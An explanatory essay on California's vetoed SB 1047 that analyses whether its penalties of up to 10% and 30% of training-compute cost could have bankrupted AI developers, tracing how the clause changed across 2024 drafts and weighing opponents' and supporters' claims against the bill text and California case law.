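# Would SB 1047's penalties have bankrupted AI developers?

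## What SB 1047's penalty clause said

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, the legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. For a first violation, the bill would have let the state Attorney General ask a court to fine a developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for each later violation. Opponents called fines of that size ruinous, while supporters called them proportionate. The legislature rewrote the clause more than once during the debate, so a developer's exposure depends a good deal on the draft.

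### The bill and its veto

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists mostly trade associations as opponents, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress.

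The enrolled text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which both houses passed and sent to the governor, applied to "covered models". A newly trained model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average market prices for renting cloud computing. A company could also become a developer under the bill by fine-tuning (further training) an existing covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state body, the Government Operations Agency, would have reset the operation thresholds, while the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

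Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write and publish a plan for managing its risks, which the bill called a safety and security protocol. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent one. Critical harms were disasters such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. A developer could not release a model that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to undergo a yearly outside audit, submit a yearly statement of compliance, and report any safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it. Failing in any of these duties violated the act, but in the enrolled text only some failures exposed a developer to the large fine.

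Newsom's stated reasons for the veto do little to settle the argument about penalties. The Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) opens with a summary of the bill that covers the required safeguards and the new oversight board but omits the fines. His objection, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), was to which models the bill covered, and it would apply whatever the size of the fines. He thought the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" because it applied to large, expensive models and not to smaller specialised ones, and he faulted it for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

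### The fine, step by step

The penalty clause is in section 22606(a)(1) of the California Legislature's enrolled text. It is one long sentence, and nearly every phrase affects how much a developer could owe.

Only the Attorney General could have sought the fine, by filing a civil lawsuit. The money would have gone into a state law-enforcement fund, not to victims, who would have kept any claims they already had under other laws.

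A developer could owe this fine only if its violation caused death or bodily harm to another person, harm to property, or theft or misappropriation of property, or constituted "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". A developer that filed its compliance statement late, with no such result, could not owe it. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an explainer on the August text, gives the same reading.

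This condition was much easier to meet than the definition of critical harm. It required neither $500 million in damage nor mass casualties. As written, modest property damage would have been enough if a violation caused it, and so would an imminent threat without any damage. The text also does not specify whose property counts. If a developer neglected its security duties and someone stole its model, the Attorney General could have argued that the theft met the condition, though no court ever ruled on that question.

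**The start date.** The fine applied only to violations on or after 1 January 2026, sixteen months after the legislature passed the bill.

The percentages applied to the cost of the computing power used to train the model, "calculated using average market prices of cloud compute at the time of training". The calculation excluded the developer's revenue and its spending on salaries, training data and running the finished model for customers. A company that trained on its own chips, or on discounted credits from a cloud provider, would have had its fine calculated at the market rate, which might be well above what it actually paid.

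The base is less clear for a company that fine-tuned someone else's model. Suppose it spent $12 million on computing power to fine-tune a model whose original training had cost $100 million. The cap on a first fine would be $1.2 million if the base is the fine-tuning alone, and $11.2 million if it includes the original training. The penalty clause does not specify which applies, but the narrower reading seems better because the bill treated a large fine-tune as the creation of a new covered model and defined its developer as the person who performed that model's "initial training".

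Both percentages were maximums, since the clause set penalties "not exceeding" them. It set no minimum, so a court could have ordered any smaller sum, and it listed no factors for choosing one. The section did list factors for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, and therefore whether there was a violation at all. These included the quality of the developer's safety protocol and how it compared with those of similar companies.

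**The two caps.** If C is the compute cost, the fine could be at most 0.10 × C for a first violation and at most 0.30 × C for any subsequent one. Take a model with a compute cost of $100 million, which is roughly the smallest newly trained model the bill covered:

- for a first violation, at most $10 million;
- for a second, at most $30 million.

The 30% cap applied afresh to each later violation, and the clause set no limit on the total.

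### What else a court could order

The fine was one item among several. Under the same section the Attorney General could also seek:

- an injunction (an order to do something or to stop doing it) or a declaration of the parties' legal position;
- monetary damages, which are payment for harm done;
- punitive damages, which punish a defendant over and above that payment;
- attorney's fees and costs;
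- any other relief the court thought appropriate.

None of these explicitly included the harm requirement, although damages presuppose that somebody suffered a loss. None had a cap either, which matters at least as much to the question of bankruptcy as the percentages do. A developer whose model contributed to a $500 million disaster could have faced a damages claim many times larger than a $10 million fine. But much of that exposure would have existed without SB 1047, since the bill left other laws untouched and people could already sue over harm caused by carelessness.

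Smaller fixed penalties applied to other kinds of breach. Operators of large computing clusters, who had to check the identity of customers buying enough power to train a covered model, faced up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a ceiling of $10 million for related violations. Auditors who broke the audit rules came under the same provision. A developer that retaliated against a whistleblower faced a penalty that California's Labor Code already laid down. (The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* puts whistleblower breaches at $50,000 each, but the enrolled text does not bear that out.)

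A company might have trained its model in a subsidiary with few assets and let that subsidiary go bankrupt when the fine arrived. To prevent this, Section 22606(c) directed courts to disregard the corporate structure and hold the affiliated companies jointly liable, to the maximum extent the law allowed, if two conditions were met: the companies had purposely and unreasonably arranged their structure to limit or avoid liability, and the structure would frustrate recovery of penalties, damages or an injunction. An ordinary parent company with an ordinary subsidiary would not have met these conditions. Where they were met, a developer's ability to pay may sometimes have depended on its parent's finances. The same subsection voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability onto its customers in exchange for access to its products.

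### How the clause changed during 2024

Legislators amended the bill ten times between March and August, according to the dates on the bill-tracking page *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (LegiPlex, 2024). Every version of the clause from 20 March onwards that bears on the dispute includes the 10% and 30% caps, but legislators changed the sum the caps applied to and the kind of violation that could trigger them.

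The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis of the 20 March text, describes a fine calculated from the cost of developing the model, excluding labour. It also describes a harm condition that applied to the other remedies, such as injunctions and orders to delete a model, but not to the fine.

An amendment on 5 June changed the penalty's base from development cost to the cost of compute at average cloud prices. The amended text on LegiPlex shows both wordings and also bars any fine for a violation before 2026. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* described the amendment as clarifying the penalty, which understates the change. Development cost would have included purchases such as data, and it would have depended on the developer's own accounts. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the AI commentator thezvi welcomed the new base as a guard against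 "Hollywood Accounting", the film industry's practice of adjusting its accounts to suit its purposes. The change did not necessarily make fines smaller. Excluding data and other purchases lowered the base, but pricing a company's own chips at cloud rental rates could raise it.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, almost two weeks after the change. Its summary still gave the penalty base as development cost excluding labour, so someone who quoted the old formula in late June may have been relying on the legislature's own staff.

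The 3 July text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) still based the fine on compute cost but reorganised the rest of the enforcement section. On paper, the penalty clause reached furthest in this version. The draft made it unlawful for a developer to fail in "any of the requirements" of the safety section, and any such failure from 2026 could draw the fine. One requirement was to send the regulator an updated copy of the safety protocol within ten business days of changing it. Under this wording, a developer of a $100 million model that missed the deadline could be fined up to $10 million, even if no one was harmed. A court could have set the fine far lower, and it is hard to imagine an Attorney General asking for the maximum over a late document.

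The July draft also had no separate scale of fines for cluster operators, and it let a second official, the Labor Commissioner, sue over whistleblower breaches. The official summaries collected in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show that this power was added in July and removed in August.

The August amendments, which TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* linked to the AI company Anthropic, added the harm requirement. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin wrote that developers would now face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk. Calvin worked for one of the bill's sponsors, so he had an incentive to present the change favourably, but his account matches the enrolled text on the compute-based fine. It is slightly too broad for penalties overall, because the Labor Code penalty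 for whistleblower breaches had no harm condition. *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024), a client note from the law firm Morgan Lewis that same month, describes the narrowing similarly.

The same package changed what counted as a violation by replacing developers' duty to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models posed no unreasonable risk of critical harm with a duty to take "reasonable care". Calvin called reasonable care the most common standard in existing tort law, the law under which people sue for injuries. The package also removed the express power to order a model's shutdown or deletion, although the enrolled text still allowed injunctions and "any other relief".

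Legislators amended the bill on 19 and 22 August. The penalty clause in the 22 August text on LegiPlex is identical to the one in the version the two houses passed on 28 and 29 August.

| Date of text | What the 10% and 30% applied to | Violations that could draw the fine | Who could sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March 2024 | Cost of developing the model, excluding labour | Any | Attorney General |
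| 5 June 2024 | Compute cost at average cloud prices | Any from 1 January 2026 | Attorney General |
| 3 July 2024 | Compute cost at average cloud prices | Any from 1 January 2026 | Attorney General; Labor Commissioner for whistleblower breaches |
| 22 August 2024, and enrolled text | Compute cost at average cloud prices | Those from 1 January 2026 that caused harm or were an imminent threat to public safety | Attorney General |

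A warning that a paperwork failure could bring a penalty equal to a tenth of a developer's compute cost was therefore correct in July but wrong in September.

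## The case that the penalties could ruin a developer

Few of SB 1047's opponents wrote explicitly that its fines would bankrupt a company. The plainest statement is in a newsletter post, From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, which discusses the August amendments and so dates from August 2024 or later. Its writer conceded that the amendments had improved the bill on criminal liability, but said that instead of arresting researchers who publish open-source models (models that anyone may download and modify), the bill "only fines them enough to bankrupt any individual or small company". The writer gave no figures and did not mention the harm requirement that the same amendments had added. The complaints in an earlier From the New World post, written after the Senate passed the bill in May, were about compliance costs, prison for perjury and the powers of a new regulator,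 not fines.

*California's Senate Bill 1047 is a troubling development for AI governance*, a commentary on an early draft from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, comes close to the same claim, saying the fines "can devastate startups and small companies". That draft's definition, quoted in Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model likely to show "similar performance" on standard tests. A startup that found a cheap way to match a large model could have fallen under the bill. By 5 June the legislature had dropped the performance test and added the $100 million floor, so the warning no longer applied to the companies it was about. Even under the early draft, the fine was a percentage of what the developer had spent, so a startup with a smaller budget would have faced a smaller fine.

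The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had investments in nearly 100 AI developers, objected to "massive penalties" in a letter its chief legal officer sent to Senator Wiener on 2 August (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). The firm cited the 10% and 30% rates but did not predict bankruptcies, and it was writing about the broader July draft.

Other groups used similar adjectives but gave no numbers. Engine (2024), which lobbies for startups, wrote of "steep penalties", and the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) wrote of "severe penalties, including criminal liability". Chamber of Progress' campaign page *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* quotes the trade group's own lawyer on "severe penalties", but most of the page is about perjury, vague duties and the cost of compliance.

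Several prominent opponents objected to parts of the bill other than these fines based on compute cost. The startup incubator Y Combinator organised a letter in June that, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*, more than 140 companies signed. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, quoted the letter's main complaints to rebut them: that developers could go to jail, that judges could stretch the bill's terms, that the computing threshold was arbitrary, and that the shutdown rule would hurt open-source AI.

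The California Chamber of Commerce led the business coalition against the bill. Its final appeal to legislators, CalChamber's *Floor Alert*, attacks "untenable liability risks" without mentioning the compute-based fines. The Chamber also publicised a study by the consultancy Encina Advisors. According to CalChamber Alert's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024), the study predicted that substantial parts of California's AI industry would close or leave the state because of uncertainty about liability in general.

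### Three meanings of "bankrupt"

Opponents who said the penalties would bankrupt developers seldom specified whether they meant a single fine, repeated fines, or the combined total of everything a court could order under the bill. There is a reasonable case for each version, though parts of it have to be drawn from the bill's text because opponents never spelled them out.

A single fine might have ruined a developer because it could be a tenth of what the developer had already spent on compute, regardless of how much cash it had left. Andreessen Horowitz noted in a footnote about legal fees that even well-funded AI startups "spend most of their money on compute". A startup might raise one large round of investment, put most of it into one training run, and owe the fine before it had significant sales, if it ever had any. The security duties began before training, so even the theft of an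 unreleased model might have led to a fine.

Because of the harm requirement, a company facing the fine would probably already have been losing customers and answering other lawsuits. Investors might not have wanted to put in new money just to pay the state. The penalty clause also didn't require courts to consider whether the developer could afford the fine.

The penalties pose a real risk of ruin to a narrow group of developers, those that could raise more than $100 million for a single model but could not find a fraction of that again. Even then, a court would have to choose a penalty near the maximum knowing that the company could not pay it.

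Opponents have a stronger argument about repeated fines, mainly because the California Legislature capped the total for cluster operators and auditors but not for developers, whose fines appear two paragraphs earlier in the same section. A court comparing the two paragraphs could have concluded that the legislature left developers' total fines uncapped on purpose.

The legislature also never defined a "violation", and a developer had many chances to commit one. The enrolled text lists eight duties to perform before training and four more before release, besides the yearly and reporting duties. Suppose that hackers steal a model and use it to wreck a company's computer systems. The Attorney General might allege four failures:

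- the developer's cybersecurity was weak;
- its staff did not follow its own safety protocol;
- its safeguards against misuse were inadequate;
- it reported the theft late.

A court could have treated these as one violation or as four. If it counted four, the 10% cap would have applied to one of them, and the 30% cap might have applied to each of the other three. That depends on the phrase "any subsequent violation", which is also unclear. It could mean a violation committed after a court has ruled on an earlier one, or simply the next one in time. Several duties recurred every year the model stayed in use, and some extended to copies and modified versions, so a popular model would have given its developer more chances to violate them.

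Vague standards make this worse, because a developer that cannot tell whether it is breaking the law cannot count its violations. Andreessen Horowitz complained that the July draft's only guidance on "reasonable assurance" was that it did not mean certainty. Part of that complaint still applies to "reasonable care," which replaced the standard in August. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, an essay from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a hypothetical case in which a prosecutor persuades a jury, years after a model's release, that safeguards its developer sincerely thought reasonable were unreasonable. Chris Lengerich, a startup founder interviewed for Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024), had the same worry about the perjury rule in the earlier draft, doubting that a judge and jury ten years later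 would interpret a forward-looking risk as he did.

Small developers had particular reason to worry about one of the factors for judging reasonable care, the comparison with similar companies' safety protocols. A startup that reached the frontier would have had its protocol compared with those written by the safety teams of the largest AI companies. The court was also to treat all the listed factors as "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer that did well on all of them could still have been fined.

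However, the harm requirement greatly weakens the stacking argument, because it applied to each violation separately. In the example of the stolen model, the Attorney General could have fined the developer for the late report only by showing that the lateness itself caused harm or amounted to an imminent threat. Before August, the bill had no such requirement, and the argument was much stronger. Vagueness makes a violation more likely but doesn't increase the fine for it.

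The claim about total liability is the most straightforward, because damages had no cap. A company that a court held responsible for a critical harm could fail even if it never paid a compute-based fine. An injunction might also have put a company with only one model to sell out of business. The Reason Foundation thought that for small firms, an order to delete a model "could mean the end of their business", and for many of them that seems more plausible than ruin by fine. The August amendments removed the express power to order deletion.

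CalChamber overstated developers' liability under the bill when it compared them to engine makers whom the law holds "automatically liable" for any dangerous car that someone else builds around their engine. Under the enrolled text, the Attorney General first had to prove a violation, which for most of the important safety duties meant proving a lack of reasonable care. The definition of critical harm also excluded harms that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled. Still, open-source developers had some reason to worry, because their duty to put safeguards in place covered certain modified versions of their models, and they could not control what strangers did with those versions.

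So the claim about total liability is the easiest of the three to defend, but it has the least to do with the 10% and 30% fines. People also disagreed about how much of that liability came from SB 1047 and how much already existed.

### Did the bill reach startups?

The penalties applied only to companies that the bill covered, and the two sides disagreed about which those were. Wiener told Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz that "startups aren't covered". Andreessen Horowitz answered that the $100 million threshold was "largely meaningless", because even early-stage AI startups had training costs that "routinely exceed" it.

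The firm's evidence was that many AI startups, including some of its own, had raised well over $100 million to fund training. But the bill counted only the cost of computing power for one model, and startups also spend their funding on salaries, data, failed experiments and other models. To be covered, a new model also had to use more than 10^26 operations in training. In June, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection put the most advanced models at the time at roughly a tenth of that. Andreessen Horowitz's letter names only three models above even the lower threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, which the bill used for fine-tuning: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and, probably, OpenAI's GPT-4.

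Opponents had a better point about the future. Andreessen Horowitz cited an estimate that the computing power used to train AI models was growing about fourfold a year, and Engine expected that developers under the bill "could, in the near future, include startups". Both also cited the falling price of computing, but this weakens their argument, because a model of a given size then costs less to train and may drop below $100 million. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) gives this as the reason for adding a price test. According to the committee's analysis, only the legislature, not a regulator, could have lowered the $100 million threshold. The rule for new models would have covered startups only once they spent more than that on a single model. Some might well have done so, but a company with that much to spend is not small in the ordinary sense.

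The record on fine-tuning is more mixed than either side acknowledged. Andreessen Horowitz claimed that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs" and that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. Brookings said the first claim misread the word "developer", and that the belief that the bill directly applied to startups was potentially the most widespread misrepresentation of the bill.

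The second claim was wrong when Andreessen Horowitz made it. A company that modified someone else's model became a developer only if its fine-tuning exceeded a threshold of computing operations, as the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) also reported in its July summary of the bill. The first claim was accurate about dollars, because on 2 August the bill had no cost threshold for fine-tuning. A regulator could also have lowered the operations threshold from 2027, and as computing got cheaper, a fairly modest company might eventually have crossed it. In late September, Brookings judged the letter against the amended bill, which included a $10 million minimum added in August after the firm wrote the letter.

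Under the enrolled text, an individual could legally be a developer, since the bill's definition of a "person" included individuals, but only by spending more than the $10 million or $100 million minimum. From the New World's phrase "any individual or small company" is therefore wrong about whom the bill covered, regardless of the size of the fines. Many startups could still have suffered indirectly, as CalChamber and Andreessen Horowitz both argued, if larger companies withdrew the models those startups built on. The startups would have lost access to the models, but they would not have been fined for it.

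Wiener's version was too strong as well. The bill had no exemption for companies with few staff or little revenue. A startup with rich backers and no sales could have counted as a developer, and so could a company that spent $12 million on a large fine-tune. A supporters' website, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, more carefully claims that the "vast majority of startups" fell outside the bill. In 2025 the same Assembly committee, Privacy and Consumer Protection, amended the successor bill, SB 53, so that a "large developer" also needed annual revenue of $100 million. Its stated reason was "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups".

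## The case that the penalties were proportionate

Supporters of SB 1047 argued mostly about who could sue and when, and about whether the bill required anything that large developers had not already promised. They rarely defended the 10% and 30% figures. The bill's text and California's law on excessive fines support a fuller defence of the penalties than most of them offered.

The penalties can be defended as proportionate because the bill capped a first fine at a tenth of the model's compute cost, so the cap grew with the project. A flat fine of $10 million would equal a tenth of the compute cost of the smallest new model the bill covered, but only a hundredth for a model that cost $1 billion. A developer could also work out the maximum first fine before it started training. However, compute cost doesn't measure the harm a violation causes or the money a company has left. For models with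 the same compute cost, the cap was the same whether the violation damaged a single server or contributed to a disaster.

The percentages were also maximums. The law firm Pillsbury (2024) wrote "up to 10%" in its note on the passed bill, but both Andreessen Horowitz, an opponent, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, a supporter, left out "up to" and listed the penalties as 10% and 30% of compute cost. Mowshowitz did so in *Guide to SB 1047*, his post on the August text.

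Only the Attorney General could have sought the fine, so competitors, customers and injured people could not have sued for it. This would have limited the number of lawsuits more than the size of each one. Andreessen Horowitz overstated the Attorney General's power when it wrote that the bill empowered the office "to impose massive penalties", because only a court could have imposed them.

Finally, supporters argued that developers could easily comply. Wiener noted that the large AI companies had already publicly committed to safety testing. The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill's requirements "not onerous", partly because the risk assessments resembled procedures that developers said they already followed. Both were addressing the burden of compliance, but a fine is easier to defend if a company can avoid it by keeping its promises.

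### How courts limit fines

SB 1047's penalty clause didn't mention a developer's ability to pay, but the federal and state constitutions prohibit excessive fines. The California Supreme Court's *People ex rel. Lockyer v. R.J. Reynolds* (2005) explains how that limit applies when the Attorney General sues a company for a civil penalty.

In 1999 the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds gave free cigarettes to 14,834 people at six events on public property. State law set a minimum penalty for each giveaway, $1,000 in most cases, and the trial court fined the company $14,826,200. The Supreme Court held that the constitutional limits applied to this civil penalty and listed four considerations, which it took from a 1998 decision of the US Supreme Court:

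- the defendant's culpability;
- the relationship between the harm and the penalty;
- the penalties in similar statutes;
- the defendant's ability to pay.

So California courts weigh ability to pay, at least when a defendant challenges a fine as excessive. The court sent the case back because the trial court had treated the company's good faith as irrelevant, without deciding whether the fine was too high. R.J. Reynolds said it had posted guards, admitted only adult smokers to its tents and honestly believed its conduct was legal. An AI developer that had made a serious effort to comply could have used the same argument, and would have had an easier time because SB 1047 set no minimum fine.

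The decision also weakens the argument that repeated fines could ruin a developer. R.J. Reynolds accused the Attorney General of delaying the lawsuit while penalties accumulated, and the court held that such a delay, if proved, would count against the fine. It cited *Walsh v. Kirby* (1974), in which it had thrown out penalties because the state's alcohol regulator accumulated nearly identical violations before bringing a charge. An Attorney General who watched a developer neglect the same duty for years, then demanded 30% of compute cost for each lapse, would have had to overcome that precedent.

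This protection has limits. In *People v. Kopp* (2025), a criminal-fines case decided more than a year after the veto, the Supreme Court of California confirmed that the excessive-fines analysis "considers ability to pay", but declined to require a hearing on ability to pay before every punitive fine. Under the test it applied, a fine is excessive if it is grossly disproportionate to the offence, and judges defer to the legislature on the appropriate punishment. In a brief in that case, the California Attorney General argued that courts must consider ability to pay as one of many factors. The same office would have found it awkward to argue later that an AI developer's finances were irrelevant.

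None of this would have guaranteed a developer's survival. If a developer had been reckless and people had died, a court could have upheld a fine the company couldn't pay. The constitutional limits on fines also don't apply to damages that compensate victims, which the bill left uncapped. But California judges already consider a civil defendant's financial condition when they review punitive damages, as the court noted in *Kopp*.

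### Wiener's claim about catastrophes

Wiener made the supporters' strongest claim in his letter of 1 July 2024 to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz. He wrote that only the Attorney General could sue under the bill, and only if a developer failed to evaluate its model or take steps against catastrophic risk "and if a catastrophe then occurs".

The claim was wrong about the bill as it stood on 1 July. That version dated from 20 June and followed amendments that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had analysed for its hearing on 18 June. According to the committee's staff, the Attorney General could obtain injunctions, deletion orders and damages only in response to "harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety". The staff described the civil penalty in a separate sentence without that condition, so it is unclear whether the condition applied to the penalty.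 Even if it did, the Attorney General could have sought the penalty over an imminent risk, before any catastrophe occurred.

The claim was also false of later versions. The 3 July text required no harm for the fine and also let the Labor Commissioner sue, so it contradicted Wiener on both points. Legislators added a harm requirement in August, but the harm it required was still far less than a catastrophe.

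Other supporters came closer to the bill's actual standard. The campaign website *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* describes suits against developers who "cause catastrophic harm or threaten public safety". Unlike Wiener's letter, this description includes threats, but it still implies that actual harm had to be catastrophic. In his list of the August changes, Mowshowitz correctly wrote that civil penalties required actual harm or imminent risk. But he set the bar for the fine too high in the same post's short summary, where he wrote that it applied when a violation caused or materially enabled a critical harm, and that otherwise the state could seek only an injunction.

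These errors matter as much as opponents' exaggerations about startups. A developer that relied on Wiener's letter would have wrongly thought it could be sued only if a disaster occurred.

### What Anthropic asked for and got

Three weeks after Wiener's letter, Anthropic, which the bill could have penalised, described the enforcement rules very differently. In a letter of 23 July 2024 to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, it correctly objected that the bill's July text let the state sue for "large penalties, even if no actual harm has occurred".

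Anthropic objected mainly to enforcement before any harm occurred. It argued that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked, so officials who enforced detailed standards that early might enforce the wrong ones. As evidence, it said its leaders had spent months drafting its safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. This undercuts the claim that developers could easily avoid fines by doing what they had already promised, since even a willing company could be unsure what its promises required.

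Anthropic asked the legislature to limit enforcement before harm to three situations:

- a developer failed to write, publish or implement a safety protocol, whose content would be up to the company;
- it made materially false statements about its protocol;
- there was an imminent, catastrophic risk to public safety.

Anthropic's letter proposed that a developer share liability for a catastrophe if defects in its protocol had materially contributed to it. Anthropic also wanted to abolish the planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and to replace deletion of a model with secure storage of a minimal number of copies. It did not ask for lower penalty percentages or a limit on the total of repeated fines. The letter would have been an obvious place to object if Anthropic had thought a 10% fine could destroy it.

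The legislature adopted some of the changes Anthropic had requested. In a letter to Governor Newsom on 21 August 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the amended bill as roughly halfway between the original and Anthropic's version. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and made enforcement before harm much narrower. In one respect, they limited the compute-based fine more than Anthropic had requested. Developers could no longer receive that fine for failing to publish a protocol, or lying about one, unless there was harm or an imminent threat, though the harm did not have to be catastrophic.

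Amodei still had concerns. The bill let the Attorney General seek an injunction to enforce any part of it before harm occurred, which Amodei called "a vector for overreach". He thought the rules for auditors were ambiguous enough to bring back some of the enforcement Anthropic had opposed. The legislature had also kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days. He did not list the fine among these concerns.

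He wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain, and that the remaining burdens would probably be manageable if the state was judicious. He called the compliance burden feasible "for companies like ours". His view is useful evidence about a large, well-funded developer that already has a safety policy, but much weaker evidence about a startup that had put most of its money into one training run. Anthropic may also have had something to gain from a law that made its competitors adopt policies like its own.

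### Did developers already face this liability?

Wiener's other main argument was that the bill added little to the legal risks developers already faced. In his July letter, he wrote that anyone harmed by a model of any size could already sue its developer under tort law, and that the liability the bill created was "profoundly smaller" than this existing liability. He repeated the comparison in an interview with Lawfare (2024). The basic rule is in section 1714 of California's Civil Code, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary.

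Andreessen Horowitz replied that existing liability was narrower than Wiener suggested. The firm wrote that contracts between developers and users govern most use of software, and that where a contract applies, courts generally bar negligence claims for "pure economic loss" (lost money without injury or property damage). It cited the California Supreme Court's 2022 decision in *Sheen v. Wells Fargo Bank*. For example, a company that loses sales because its AI model gives poor answers would usually have to rely on its contract with the developer rather than sue for negligence.

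The firm was right about purely economic loss, but the bill was mainly about other kinds of harm. People injured by a biological weapon have suffered more than economic loss, and they probably have no contract with the developer. The rule might matter more after a cyberattack that mostly cost businesses revenue. It gives a developer much less protection against claims for deaths, injuries and damaged property.

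But an injured person suing under existing law could still find it hard to connect the developer's carelessness to what a stranger did with the model. Anthropic noted that courts would not hold a laptop manufacturer responsible if a terrorist used the laptop to plan an attack. It thought AI developers should have a greater duty because they can train their models to refuse such requests. In the August letter, Amodei said one benefit of SB 1047 was that it clarified tort law so that developers "may share responsibility" for foreseeable misuse. If he was right, the bill might have made some damages claims easier to win, and Wiener was too quick to treat the existing liability as settled.

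Wiener's argument about size was better supported, since damages after a disaster could far exceed the fine even without the bill. Mowshowitz predicted that under existing law a careless developer whose model caused a critical harm would get sued and was "probably going to lose big". Still, Andreessen Horowitz was correct that SB 1047 expanded liability, because the compute-based fine was new and a developer would have owed it on top of any damages.

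### Were the fines too small?

A penalty cap that is small relative to a developer's budget may also be too small to change its behaviour. For a model with a compute cost of $100 million, the maximum first fine would be $10 million, or 2% of the $500 million damage threshold in the bill's definition of critical harm. If a precaution cost $15 million, the first fine alone would give the developer no financial reason to take it, even if the developer were certain to be caught.

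Damages, injunctions and the higher cap for later violations would also deter developers, so the fine did not have to do so by itself. Anthropic wanted liability after a catastrophe to be the deterrent. Mowshowitz thought the bill's main addition to existing law was transparency, because outsiders could read a developer's safety plan and object before anything went wrong. Liability deters less when a company is worth far less than the damage it might cause, since it can't lose more than it has, and a higher fine would not have solved that problem.

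## How large the fines could have been, and who could have paid them

The most a developer could owe for several violations depends on how a court counts them. Let C be the compute cost and n the number of violations involving one model. If the court counts each violation separately, applying the 10% cap to the first and the 30% cap to every later one, the maximum total is

0.10C + 0.30C(n − 1)

For a model with a compute cost of $100 million, each violation after the first can add a fine of as much as $30 million, so the total could equal the entire compute cost by the fourth violation. The middle column below uses an estimated cost for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI.

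| Violations | $100 million model | Grok 4 (about $490 million) | $1 billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | $49 million | $100 million |
| 2 | $40 million | $196 million | $400 million |
| 3 | $70 million | $343 million | $700 million |
| 4 | $100 million | $490 million | $1 billion |

These worst cases assume that every violation met the harm requirement, that the court imposed the maximum each time, and that it took "subsequent" to mean any later violation. Under these assumptions, four failures behind one incident involving a $100 million model could cost the developer $100 million. The total falls to $40 million if the 30% cap applies only after a court has ruled on an earlier violation, and to $10 million if the court treats the whole incident as one violation. The method of counting could therefore change the total tenfold, compared with the threefold difference between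 the two percentages.

The clause is also unclear about developers with several models. The higher cap was 30% "of that value", meaning the compute cost of the model in question, which suggests that the cap starts again at 10% for each model. But a court could have read "first violation" as the developer's first with any model. If a company had already broken the law with one model and then broke it with a new model whose compute cost $1 billion, the maximum penalty for the new violation would have been $100 million on the first reading and $300 million on the second.

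### What training costs

The $490 million figure for Grok 4 comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks computing and spending in AI. One of its two methods multiplies 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips by a rental price of about $2 an hour. The bill would have priced the computing in much the same way. The number of hours is uncertain because Epoch inferred it largely from xAI's vague public statements.

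Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 operations, five times the bill's threshold, and in September 2026 Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run. A chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, based on Epoch's database, shows that the most expensive run was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars in July 2026. Epoch has cost estimates for only some models, so there may have been more expensive runs. Epoch's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. If that trend held after Grok 4, the most expensive run a year later would cost about $1.7 billion. The $1 billion column in the table is therefore a reasonable guess for a leading model in 2026, and may be low.

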